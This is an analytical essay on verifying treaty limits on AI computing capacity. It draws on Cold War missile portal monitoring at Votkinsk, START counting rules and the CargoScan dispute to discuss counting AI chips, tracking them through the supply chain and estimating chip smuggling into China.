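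Server racks are large and far fewer than chips, so inspectors could count them quickly. A rack is also the nearest equivalent to a missile launcher, because it supplies the power, cooling and connections that chips need. But racks vary in computing capacity even more than chips do. A rack with four standard H100 servers holds 32 chips, while a GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, each more powerful, and has nearly six times the capacity.

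Site power is better as a check on a declaration than as the unit a treaty limits. Outsiders can estimate it, but a limit on power would permit more compute with every improvement in efficiency. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, so 20,000 H100s would need about 20 megawatts. The same computing capacity in GB200 racks, which draw roughly 120 kilowatts each, would need about 13 megawatts. Power consumption also doesn't show whether a building contains AI chips or ordinary servers, and an owner can install more electrical capacity than it uses.

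Operations per second come closest to what a limit on computing capacity is meant to control. But nobody can observe them from outside, so inspectors would have to identify the chips and look up their ratings. The rating is a theoretical maximum, and real work runs more slowly. Counting at the maximum, like counting every SS-24 at ten warheads, avoids arguments about how well the owner uses the equipment.

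Operations per second are also easy to confuse with the total number of operations. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a flow and a stock. According to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), the computing company DataCanvas uses a unit equal to 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second sustained for one hour, which looks like a measure of capacity but is an amount of work. Limits on how much compute a state owns have to be set in operations per second, and limits on the size of a training run in total operations.

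The most practical choice is to combine two of these units. Inspectors would count chips by model, which they can do by hand, and the treaty would assign each model a figure in operations per second.

### Converting chips into reference-chip units

Commercial computing offers a precedent for such conversions. Amazon's cloud business once rated its servers in units equal to the capacity of an ordinary processor from 2006 or 2007, which let customers compare newer machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* similarly uses the H100 as its unit because the chip is familiar. The paper compares chips by operations per second, on the grounds that this matters more than their other features.

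If the H100 is the reference chip, one H100 is one reference-chip unit, and the value of any other chip is its 16-bit rating divided by 989. Nvidia's older A100 has a rating of 312, so

312 ÷ 989 = 0.315 units.

In the invented example of State A, each site of 20,000 units could hold 20,000 H100s or about 63,400 A100s. It could also hold a mixture, such as 10,000 H100s and 31,698 A100s, with each type making up almost exactly 10,000 units. The table applies the same conversion to two more Nvidia chips, including the H20, which Nvidia designed for sale to China under American export controls.

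| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Reference-chip units per chip | Chips in a site of 20,000 units | Memory per chip (gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 0.15 | about 133,600 | 96 |
| A100 | 312 | 0.32 | about 63,400 | 80 |
| H100 | 989 | 1.00 | 20,000 | 80 |
| GB200 (one of 72 in a rack) | 2,500 | 2.53 | about 7,900 | 186 |

The treaty would have to specify the rating precisely. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high that applies only when many of the numbers in a calculation are zero, and the draft agreement excludes it. Chips also work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so the draft gives a second measure, total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100 this is 989 × 16, or 15,824. A chip that performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers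 gets the same score for both, so its owner gains nothing by choosing which to report.

Memory is harder to account for because the H20 counts as only 0.15 units but has more memory than an H100, and memory matters a lot when a chip is running a trained model. The draft therefore applies its threshold of 16 H100s to memory as well as to operations per second. Fourteen H20s have the computing speed of about two H100s, but their 1,344 gigabytes of memory exceed the 1,280 gigabytes of 16 H100s, so they would have to be in a monitored facility.

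That test works for deciding which groups to monitor, but a national total requires a single number for each chip. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* describes a commercial unit that Kohlenberg proposed in May 2026. It also sets the H100 at 1.00, but it combines the chip's speed with the speed of the accompanying ordinary processor, the amount of memory, and the rate at which the chip can read that memory. The formula gives the chip's speed a weight of 0.50 and the memory rate a weight of 0.20, but it applies them to raw figures in different units. As a result, the memory rate supplies 56 percent of the H100's score and the chip's speed only 41 percent.

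The same formula gives the H20, which reads memory at about 4,000 gigabytes per second, about 0.76 units, assuming the same ordinary processor. A million H20s would count as about 760,000 units, five times as many as under the simpler rule. A state that owned many H20s would prefer the simpler rule, but its rivals might not. The parties would have to bargain over the formula, as the Soviet Union bargained over the 40 percent rule. The simpler rule is probably good enough for a treaty mainly about training, but a treaty concerned with running models would need to give memory some weight.

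### Presuming that a rack is full

Inspectors would have trouble counting every chip at 50 sites, so a treaty could borrow START's presumption about launchers and canisters. The treaty would assign each type of rack the computing capacity of the largest set of chips sold for it. Each rack would count at that capacity, whether or not its owner had filled it, from the day it left the assembly plant until inspectors saw the owner dismantle it.

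A GB200 NVL72 rack would count as 72 chips, or 182 units, so inspectors at one of State A's sites would only have to identify and count the racks. They would allow 109 racks, or 19,838 units, because one more would bring the site to 20,020. If ten of the racks were half empty, they would still use up 1,820 units of State A's limit. State A could avoid the loss by filling the empty slots, which would also make the presumed figure correct. The same presumption would suit shipping containers, since inspectors could count a closed container at the most it could hold.

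START's 40 percent rule suggests how to count racks that a state declares at an unrealistically low capacity. Suppose State A introduces a rack with a 120-kilowatt power supply and declares that the rack holds 36 chips of 1.2 kilowatts each. The treaty could assume that at least 60 percent of the power, or 72 kilowatts, is for chips. That is enough for 60 chips, so the rack would count as 60. The 60 percent figure is only an illustration, and engineers would have to work out a fair one.

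The greater risk is that a rack contains more computing power than the treaty attributes to it. A missile sealed in its canister is hard to swap for a larger one, but technicians routinely replace the servers in a rack, and the new ones could be more powerful. A treaty could discourage such upgrades with a version of SALT II's type rule. If inspectors found a more powerful chip in one rack, every rack of that type would count at the higher figure. Inspectors would still have to open some randomly chosen racks to have a chance of finding such a chip.

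Data centers also need spare chips to replace those that fail. START could leave spare missiles out of its main limit because they were useless without launchers, which were scarce and also limited. A spare chip is useless without a server, but servers are much easier to obtain. Counting every working chip toward one total, installed or not, would be safer. State A could then keep 20,000 units of spares only by reducing its 50 sites to 19,600 units each. A separate allowance of the same size would be more convenient for State A, but those spares could equip an entire hidden site.

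### Where chips differ from missiles

Chips are numerous and small enough to carry in a bag. The Soviet Union had 321 deployed mobile launchers in 1990, so an error of one launcher was about 0.3 percent of the force. The same percentage of State A's compute is 3,000 units, enough for a useful small data center. The starting figures for chips are also much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

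Chips also become obsolete much faster than missiles. The chips in the GB200 rack are rated eight times as high as the A100, which Nvidia announced four years earlier. START's list of existing types changed slowly, but the parties to a compute treaty would have to rate new chips every year. They would need a default for any chip not yet on the list, such as the highest speed measured on it, as START counted a new missile at the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in tests.

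Perhaps the hardest difference to deal with is that chips are in ordinary commercial use. Companies did not own ICBMs for business purposes, and ICBMs were easy to distinguish from consumer products. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* acknowledges that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. A strict version of SALT II's type rule would count every chip of a type that anyone had ever used to train an AI model, including the graphics cards in millions of gaming computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors out of their analysis. A treaty could do the same by counting only chips above a certain rating, but a state could then assemble some uncounted capacity from weaker chips.

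START required each side to update its data every six months and to report individual changes within five days. In a commercial stock of a million chips, failures, sales and replacements would change the figures every day.

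## Monitoring the factory gate at Votkinsk, 1988 to 2009

Mobile missiles are easiest to count as they leave the factory, before their owner can disperse or hide them. The Soviet Union shipped finished missiles by rail, and an assembly plant has few exits wide enough for a railcar. An inspector at the right exit can count each new missile without having to search for it later. *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (Lewis 2009) describes this as a safeguard against a breakout from the treaty using missiles designed to be hard to find.

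In portal monitoring, resident foreign inspectors continuously watch a factory's fence and exits. Americans did this at the Votkinsk missile plant from July 1988 to December 2009. Under the INF Treaty, they had to make sure that no banned missile left among the permitted ones, and under START they also had to count the permitted ones.

### Two missiles that looked alike

Votkinsk was a closed city of about 100,000 people near the Ural Mountains, roughly 1,000 kilometers from Moscow. Its plant had assembled three of the missile types that the INF Treaty banned, including the SS-20, and it still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty did not cover. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages and traveled in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-25 had three stages rather than two, and its second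 stage was 3.07 meters long, compared with 2.87 meters for the SS-20, but an inspector could not see either difference from outside a sealed canister.

Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, explains the American worry that the Soviet Union would sneak out an SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister. The Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* said it was unclear why anyone would hide a less capable missile inside the shell of a more capable one. The doubt was reasonable, but the INF Treaty allowed no SS-20s, and the US government wanted to be able to confirm that none were leaving the factory.

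Soviet negotiators acknowledged that missiles assembled at Votkinsk resembled the banned ones, and proposed letting American inspectors there use sensors and imaging devices. The treaty let the inspectors look inside a few canisters each year. If, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months in a row without assembling such missiles, both sides would lose the right to monitor until assembly resumed.

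### How a railcar left the plant

The INF Treaty allowed each side to keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. Under the inspection rules reproduced by FAS, all large shipments had to leave through a single portal. The plant could have no more than two other exits, where the inspectors could install sensors. Aircraft could not land inside the fence except in an emergency. These rules let 30 people, too few to search a missile factory, monitor it by watching the fence and at most three exits.

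Colonel Douglas Englund led the first American team to Votkinsk on July 2, 1988. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* describes how the team began patrolling the 4.7-kilometer perimeter that day and checking every vehicle that came out. The inspectors worked in pairs on round-the-clock shifts from a small compound 50 yards in front of the main exit. By June 1989 they had traffic lights, gates, television cameras and infrared scanners that measured the outline of each truck or railcar. A computer used the measurements to determine whether the vehicle was big enough to hold a banned missile.

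Before a shipment reached the portal, the Soviets had to declare it if it was large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage. They had to state whether it held a missile or stage at least that large. The inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle, and had to let it go if it was too small or too light to contain one.

The inspectors could look inside any large vehicle that was said to hold no missile. When they saw a container or covered object big enough to hold a banned missile, the burden was on the plant to show them that there was none inside.

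If the Soviets declared a missile, the inspectors measured its canister from outside and had the right to image the contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and measure the stages without removing the missile. The inspectors chose which canisters to open, so the Soviets could not prepare a few compliant ones in advance.

Eight openings a year would have been a modest check on their own. If 80 missiles left in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have had a one-in-ten chance of finding it. If ten of the 80 were disguised, inspectors would have found at least one about two times in three. An imaging machine could check every missile, which is why the United States considered its monitoring incomplete without one.

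At the end of each month the inspectors wrote a report giving the number of vehicles declared to contain missiles. An inspector and a Soviet escort signed it, and each government kept a copy.

### The Soviet post in Utah

The United States made no missile that resembled a banned one, so the Soviet Union had no equivalent of Votkinsk to monitor. For reciprocity, the treaty let the Soviets monitor a plant that had formerly made INF missiles or parts of them. They chose Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had stopped making rocket motors for the Pershing II missile in June 1987, before the monitoring began.

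The inspectors still had plenty to do because Hercules made other rocket motors on the 185-acre site, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check whether a large item exceeded the dimensions of the Pershing II's first stage, 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters across. In December 1989 the two governments reduced the length used for this check to 3.25 meters.

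The Los Angeles Times counted 28 American television cameras at Votkinsk and four Soviet ones at Magna. The Soviets used a long pole with black and white stripes instead of an infrared scanner like the Americans had. They had the same right to install an X-ray machine but never did. The newspaper concluded that the American technology was sometimes "overkill". The comparison is a little unfair, because the Soviets did not have to tell a banned missile from a permitted one inside the same kind of canister.

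Almost every right was reciprocal, so the treatment of inspectors at one site affected the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk kept raising the treatment of their own inspectors at Magna, so Englund and Colonel George Connell, who took turns commanding the American post, often flew to Magna when they returned to the United States.

Hercules was also a private company, and one lesson for later treaties in GAO's *Arms Control* (1991) was to give contractors a chance to respond to proposals that affect their property. The report also noted the need to find and hire trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect.

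### The CargoScan dispute of March 1990

CargoScan was the American X-ray machine for examining missiles inside railcars. A cable pulled the railcar through a building, where the machine measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was enough to distinguish the two missiles. The treaty permitted only a partial view of each missile, but a powerful X-ray machine could have revealed details of the rocket motor, perhaps including the composition of its fuel.

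The machine did not exist when the two countries signed the treaty in December 1987. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in June 1989, a year after the treaty took effect, the Soviets still had to approve the technical documents and finish the buildings, and the Americans still had to deliver and test the equipment. The Soviets would then have to approve the equipment and the operating procedures. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, complained that the machine should have been in place the previous December.

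On December 21, 1989, the two governments signed a memorandum on inspections that covered CargoScan's requirements and installation. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared the system ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the arrangements for storing magnetic tapes, the procedures for joint operation and the safety of the X-rays. Lifflander (2015), one of the American inspectors, adds in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried that the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and that the images might reveal design details. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorized the machine and its procedures.

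On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand, and Peterson asked for a scan. The Soviets refused because they had not agreed that CargoScan was ready. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into a nearby building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly while their governments discussed what to do.

An American newspaper column claimed that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the inspectors. Lifflander denies this and recalls the guards putting their rifles on the floor while the inspectors tossed a football around. The Defense Ministry fined the plant for late deliveries caused by the delay, and the Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000.

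On the evening of March 9, Soviet officials announced that the railcar would leave immediately and that others would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its rights under the treaty. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, as expected for an SS-25. The railcar then left. Two more missile railcars left that day after manual inspection, although the Americans objected to their leaving unscanned.

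Secretary of State James Baker protested officially to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk reviewing the system. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept CargoScan within the terms of the memorandum. By the end of March the machine was scanning railcars. Lifflander writes that the United States classed the incident as an "ambiguity" under the treaty rather than a violation.

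Both sides had reasonable arguments. The Americans had waited 21 months to use a right that their verification plan was based on. The Soviets had to let foreigners X-ray one of their newest missiles, which the treaty did not limit. American officials had privately said that earlier Soviet requests for test results were reasonable.

The negotiators agreed to use an imaging machine before anyone had built it, and left some details of its operation to later talks. Scanning required Soviet approval, so the Soviet Union could delay it by withholding approval while the plant kept making missiles that it needed to ship. The speed of the eventual settlement suggests that the experts could have resolved these points earlier. A better agreement would have specified a tested machine, the data it could store and who would decide when it was ready.

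It would also have specified what inspectors could do if the machine was unavailable. For the first railcar, opening the canister was the substitute. But the Americans could have canisters opened only eight times a year, far too few to replace a machine meant to examine every missile.

### What START added

START took effect on December 5, 1994, and extended portal monitoring to plants that assembled mobile ICBMs, though few plants qualified in practice. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* notes that the right to monitor also covered any plant that began such work later.

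| Plant | Product of interest | Monitored by | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk, Russia | SS-20 (banned), SS-25 and later SS-27 | United States | July 1988 to May 2001 under INF; January 1995 to December 2009 under START |
| Magna, Utah | Pershing II motors (banned) | Soviet Union, then Russia | July 1988 to May 2001 under INF |
| Pavlograd, Ukraine | SS-24 | United States | January to May 1995 under START |
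| Promontory, Utah | MX | No permanent post | Russia's right to a post under START ended in April 2001 |

*Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the American post at Votkinsk, explains why monitoring at Pavlograd and Promontory was brief. The United States and Ukraine agreed to end the work at Pavlograd after five months. Russia's right to monitor Promontory, where Thiokol assembled the MX, ended a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile. From mid-2001, therefore, the United States had resident monitors at a Russian missile plant, but Russia had none at an American one.

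START's exit procedure resembled INF's but allowed less inspection of the missile. Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an escort had to declare a large shipment at least 30 minutes before it reached the portal and provide a written list of the missiles inside. The monitors looked at each canister, measured it at places the escort chose, and had to let it leave. They had no right to X-ray or open a canister that the host declared to contain a missile.

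START presumed that every canister held a missile, so a state could gain by declaring a full canister empty, while declaring an empty one full gained it nothing. The host therefore had to prove that a canister it declared empty held no missile, by removing an end cap, taking out the contents or letting the monitors image them. The remaining risk at Votkinsk was that a banned SS-20 could be hidden in an SS-25 canister, and INF's own checks continued there until 2001.

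If a railcar had to go out through the portal only to reverse direction, the rules required two monitors to accompany it until it returned and prohibited unloading it on the way.

Hosts also had more control over resident monitors than over visiting inspectors. Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a government could reject any proposed monitor it found unacceptable. It could reject a visiting inspector only if the person was under criminal indictment or had previously been convicted or expelled.

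START's most useful addition at the gate was the unique identifier, a different number for each missile. The monitors at Votkinsk recorded it as the missile left. For missiles shipped in canisters, the number was on the canister.

Identifiers let inspectors at other sites later check missiles against the factory count. Suppose monitors had recorded missiles numbered 1 to 40, and an inspector at a base then found a new missile numbered 43. Either the monitors had missed three missiles or the missile came from somewhere else. A second missile numbered 17 would be just as suspicious. Without numbers, the extra missile would look like any other SS-25, and the inspector would have to count the whole force to discover that there was one too many. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted in *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) that counterfeit-proof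 tags would make secret production easier to uncover.

The treaty also tried to stop a state from shipping the main parts of a missile out of a plant and assembling them elsewhere. The largest of these parts is the first stage. At plants that made mobile ICBMs with several warheads, monitors could check vehicles and containers up to five times a year to confirm that no first-stage motors left with their nozzles attached. Of the two plants with American monitors, only Pavlograd made such a missile at the time, so monitors used this right for five months at most.

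Suspect-site inspections covered other factories. According to FAS, they were meant to help confirm that certain plants were not secretly assembling mobile ICBMs or their first stages. The inspections could begin in May 1995, 165 days after the treaty took effect. Pavlograd became subject to them when its monitors left.

These inspections had two serious limits. They covered only plants on an agreed list, so a state planning secret production would use a plant that was not on it. They also counted against the quota for routine inspections of declared forces, so each visit to a suspect plant meant one fewer visit to a missile base. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that a country could also inspect some sites without any particular suspicion, to keep the other side guessing about what the inspecting country's intelligence services knew.

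### Costs, staff and numbers of missiles

The post at Votkinsk was cheap by the standards of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it cost $45 million to $50 million to set up and $10 million to $20 million a year to run, in 1990 dollars. CargoScan cost about $40 million, including research and development. The office expected all inspection and compliance under START to cost the United States $100 million to $390 million a year.

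Staff accounted for much of the running cost. Each rotation of 30 people cost about $645,000 to $780,000 in pay, expenses and flights, and the roughly 15 rotations a year cost about $10 million to $12 million in total. At first, the Hughes Technical Services Company supplied up to 23 of the 30 people, including engineers, technicians, linguists and cooks. By 2007 individual tours lasted three, six or 18 weeks. A nurse who arrived in 1991 described watching the gate in 12-hour shifts and having to ask a day ahead for permission to leave the compound.

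Hosting Soviet inspectors cost the United States more than sending its own. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it spent $105 million to $110 million to set up the post at Magna and $20 million to $30 million a year to support it. Most of the setup money reportedly went on secure communications in the surrounding area, so that the inspectors could not collect information unrelated to the treaty. These figures are approximate because, according to GAO, agencies did not always record treaty costs separately.

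Public information about the number of missiles is much vaguer. The INF Treaty barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission. The Washington Times (2009) reported only that Russia had built "dozens" of missiles in the 15 years since START monitoring began. Even so, according to Brookings' *The End of START*, the inspectors had given the United States a good count of Russia's mobile missiles.

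### The end of monitoring in 2009

START was due to expire on December 5, 2009. In late 2008 the Bush administration offered Russia a replacement without monitoring at Votkinsk. Paula DeSutter, the State Department official then responsible for verification, explained that the proposal limited warheads but not missiles, so the United States did not need to count every missile Russia built. Officials in the Obama administration said the offer had left them "stuck" with closing the post. DeSutter replied that they could have asked for monitoring again once they decided to limit missiles as well.

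Russia's own objection, according to a source quoted in RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009), was that its inspectors had not monitored a comparable American plant since 2001.

Reports differ on how hard the United States tried to stay. The Washington Times wrote that the Obama administration had decided not to seek an extension. RIA Novosti reported that Washington still insisted on monitoring. AFP's *US inspectors quit Russia missile plant as treaty ends* (2009), which relied on press reports and outside experts, reported that Moscow had refused. The firmest evidence is DeSutter's confirmation that the 2008 proposal omitted Votkinsk, which shows that the United States was willing to give up the post before Obama took office.

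On October 20, 2009, the United States and Russia signed an agreement to close the Votkinsk monitoring site. The text, in Scoop's *Start Follow-On Negotiations, Geneva* (2009), required the Americans to leave by the day START expired, remove their equipment or hand it over, and return the buildings in usable condition. The last 20 inspectors left on December 4. New START, signed four months later, did not include portal monitoring.

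Critics thought the loss of monitoring was dangerous. A Republican Senate aide warned that Russia could deploy hundreds of missiles without the United States knowing. Linton Brooks, who had negotiated START, disagreed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quoted him as saying that the original fear of large numbers of spare missiles and launchers "has proven not to be a genuine worry".

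Russia's slow production supports Brooks's argument. Russia had built only dozens of missiles in 15 years, so it would have had to build them much faster to add hundreds. But the United States knew this rate partly because it had inspectors at the gate. The slow production they observed made the post seem less necessary in 2009, but did not guarantee that production would stay slow after they left.

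### What monitors at a gate cannot see

A portal count measures new production. To estimate a state's whole force, its treaty partner also has to know how many missiles the state had already built and how many it has since fired or destroyed:

missiles now = missiles built before monitoring + missiles counted at the gate − missiles fired or destroyed.

Suppose a state declares that it had built 300 missiles before the monitors arrived, when the true number was 330. If the monitors then count 100 more and none leave the force, its treaty partner will believe the total is 400. The true total will be 430, and the error will remain 30 however long the monitors stay.

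The American monitors could not count missiles that had left the plant before they arrived. The first SS-25 regiments had entered service in 1985, three years before the team reached Votkinsk. The gap was larger at Pavlograd. The Soviet Union already had 89 SS-24s deployed in September 1990, more than four years before monitoring began there. AI chips would pose the same problem on a larger scale, since chip plants have already shipped millions of them. With missiles, the problem shrinks somewhat over time, because they age and an owner cannot replace a hidden stock from a monitored plant without adding to the count.

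Inspectors at Votkinsk also could not see what another factory was making. Their presence made cheating harder, because a state that wanted uncounted missiles would have needed a second assembly plant with its own supply of rocket motors. The United States depended on satellites, other intelligence and suspect-site inspections to find such a plant, and those inspections covered only the factories on the agreed list.

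## Accounting for AI chips from factory to data center

American monitors could count new SS-25s at Votkinsk because one plant assembled the missiles and the Soviet government controlled its exits. AI chips pass through plants in several countries, most of them privately owned, and companies had sold millions of chips before anyone drafted a treaty to limit them. Inspectors would need a good place to count new chips, an inventory of those already sold, and a way to follow each chip to a data center.

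### Where a gate could stand

An AI chip begins at a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints the same circuit dozens of times on a disk of silicon called a wafer. Each copy is called a die. Nvidia, Google and AMD design their own AI chips but rely mainly on TSMC of Taiwan to make the dies. A packaging plant then joins the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that AI work needs in large amounts. Server manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and install the boards in racks. The racks go to a data center, sometimes through a distributor and a reseller.

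| Stage | Main companies and places | How many places to watch | What an inspector could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan; SMIC in China, for Huawei | Fewer than 20 plants | Wafers, with an uncertain number of good dies |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea; Micron of the United States | Few | Memory stacks |
| Packaging | TSMC and a few contractors, mostly in Taiwan; Chinese plants for Huawei | Few | Finished chips |
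| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Super Micro and others, in many countries | Many | Boards and racks |
| Shipping and resale | Distributors, resellers and freight companies | Very many | Sealed crates |
| Installation | Data center operators | Tens of thousands of data centers, of which a small share hold AI chips | Racks in use |

The figure of fewer than 20 fabs comes from Scher and Thiergart. But a fab is a poor place for the official count, because a wafer has room for roughly 60 dies the size of an H100's and some of them will be defective. The same fab may also make phone processors, so inspectors would have to learn what was on each wafer.

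A chip packaging plant is a better equivalent of the Votkinsk missile plant, which also assembled its product from parts made elsewhere. The chips that leave a packaging plant are finished and of a known model, and there are still few such plants. START counted missiles from the time they left the factory, and a similar rule could count chips from the time they leave packaging.

Inspectors could check the packaging plant's figures against memory shipments. An H100 uses five memory stacks, so if memory makers shipped a million stacks to a plant that made only H100s, it could have produced at most 200,000 chips. If the plant reported 180,000, the remaining 100,000 stacks would be enough for another 20,000 chips, as many as one of State A's sites holds. The plant would have to show inspectors the unused stacks or explain where they went.

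The methods used at Votkinsk would not work for so many chips. In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had shipped about six million of its newest processors in four quarters, counting each package as two processors. That is about three million packages a year, or more than 8,000 a day, compared with the dozens of missiles that Russia built in 15 years. Machines would have to read the serial numbers while monitors checked the machines and opened a sample of the boxes.

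### Huawei, Taiwan and the question of jurisdiction

A gate in Taiwan would miss the AI chips that China makes for itself. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2025, when Chinese companies held 41 percent. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer. Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Its 910C chip is rated at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.79 reference-chip units, so 200,000 of them would equal about 158,000 units, nearly as many as eight of State A's sites hold. Huawei planned to raise its output in 2026, so a treaty negotiated now would have to account for a larger number.

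Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking these machines, and think that watching such bottlenecks could probably prevent covert chip production for years. But SMIC has made Huawei's dies with an older, much more common type of machine, so inspectors would have to visit the Chinese plants.

China could admit inspectors to the chip plants on its territory, just as the Soviet Union admitted Americans to Votkinsk, because those plants are under its laws. TSMC's plants would be harder to inspect. If the United States and China signed a compute treaty, most of the chips it limited would come from private plants in Taiwan, which neither government controls. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and Taiwan would hardly welcome Chinese inspectors at its most valuable factories.

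The INF Treaty dealt with a milder version of this problem. The United States had bases for its INF missiles in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and those five governments signed a separate agreement to admit Soviet inspectors. For chips, Taiwan and South Korea could make a similar agreement with an international inspectorate with no staff from either rival.

Washington could act sooner by ordering Nvidia and AMD to report the serial number and buyer of every chip. China would then have to trust American companies' reports when it checked the American total. Such reports also show only the first buyer. TSMC knew which Chinese customer had ordered a die, but not that the die would end up in a Huawei processor. It stopped supplying that customer in 2024, after the die was found there.

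### The opening inventory

The first count of existing chips would be the least reliable part of the system. START's two main parties exchanged figures for a few hundred mobile launchers, most of which satellites had photographed. For AI chips, Scher and Thiergart know of no central record, only public estimates that are often very uncertain. They would have each country declare its data centers and register the chips inside. Inspectors would then look for a random sample of those chips. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult at first, but think the small number of chip makers would help inspectors locate a significant fraction of existing chips.

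Inspectors could use the makers' sales records to compare what a country declares with what it received. Suppose the records show that companies in State A received 1,090,000 reference-chip units before the treaty. State A documents 40,000 units that it resold abroad and 20,000 that it scrapped. It should have 1,030,000 left, but it declares 1,000,000 at its 50 sites.

The missing 30,000 units are only 3 percent of the declared total, but they would fill one and a half of State A's sites. They might be broken chips that nobody recorded, exports with lost paperwork, or chips installed in a hidden data center.

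The gap could be much larger worldwide. According to figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, about 17 percent of frontier AI chips belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Most of these chips are presumably in ordinary use, but even if inspectors found four-fifths of them, more than 3 percent of the world's stock would remain unaccounted for.

A treaty could handle the gap with a counting rule modeled on START's presumption about missile canisters. Every chip a maker had shipped to State A could count against its limit until State A produced the chip, proved its export or let inspectors see it destroyed. State A would then have to give up 30,000 declared units or find the missing ones. The rule would be hard on an honest country with poor records, so the parties might allow a year or two to search before it took effect.

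### Smuggled chips

Sales records are least useful for chips that reach a country illegally, because the paperwork names a different destination. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and attempts to enforce the restriction show how easily chips can go untracked.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This would be about 2 percent of the world's stock, but equal to 40 percent of the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. These schemes set a minimum for the amount of smuggling, but nobody knows whether 50 percent or 90 percent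 of it goes undetected.

A newer estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be 1.5 million H100s, at one kilowatt for each chip and its share of the building's power. If the chips were all in GB200 racks, which use more power per chip, there would be about 900,000. The older and newer estimates may cover different periods, but a treaty's opening inventory could not rest on figures that differ by a factor of two or three.

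Trade statistics offer an independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 100,000 of them, or fewer after paying for the rest of each server. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods traveling through a third port, so investigators can use this kind of gap to decide where to look, but not to determine how many chips are missing. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace chips to China through university purchases and transshipment.

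The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to two congressional committees behind closed doors. A Democratic member said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). According to the Republican majority, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Nvidia's records, which the Commerce Department had requested in May 2025, would presumably show the number, but not what Megaspeed did with the chips.

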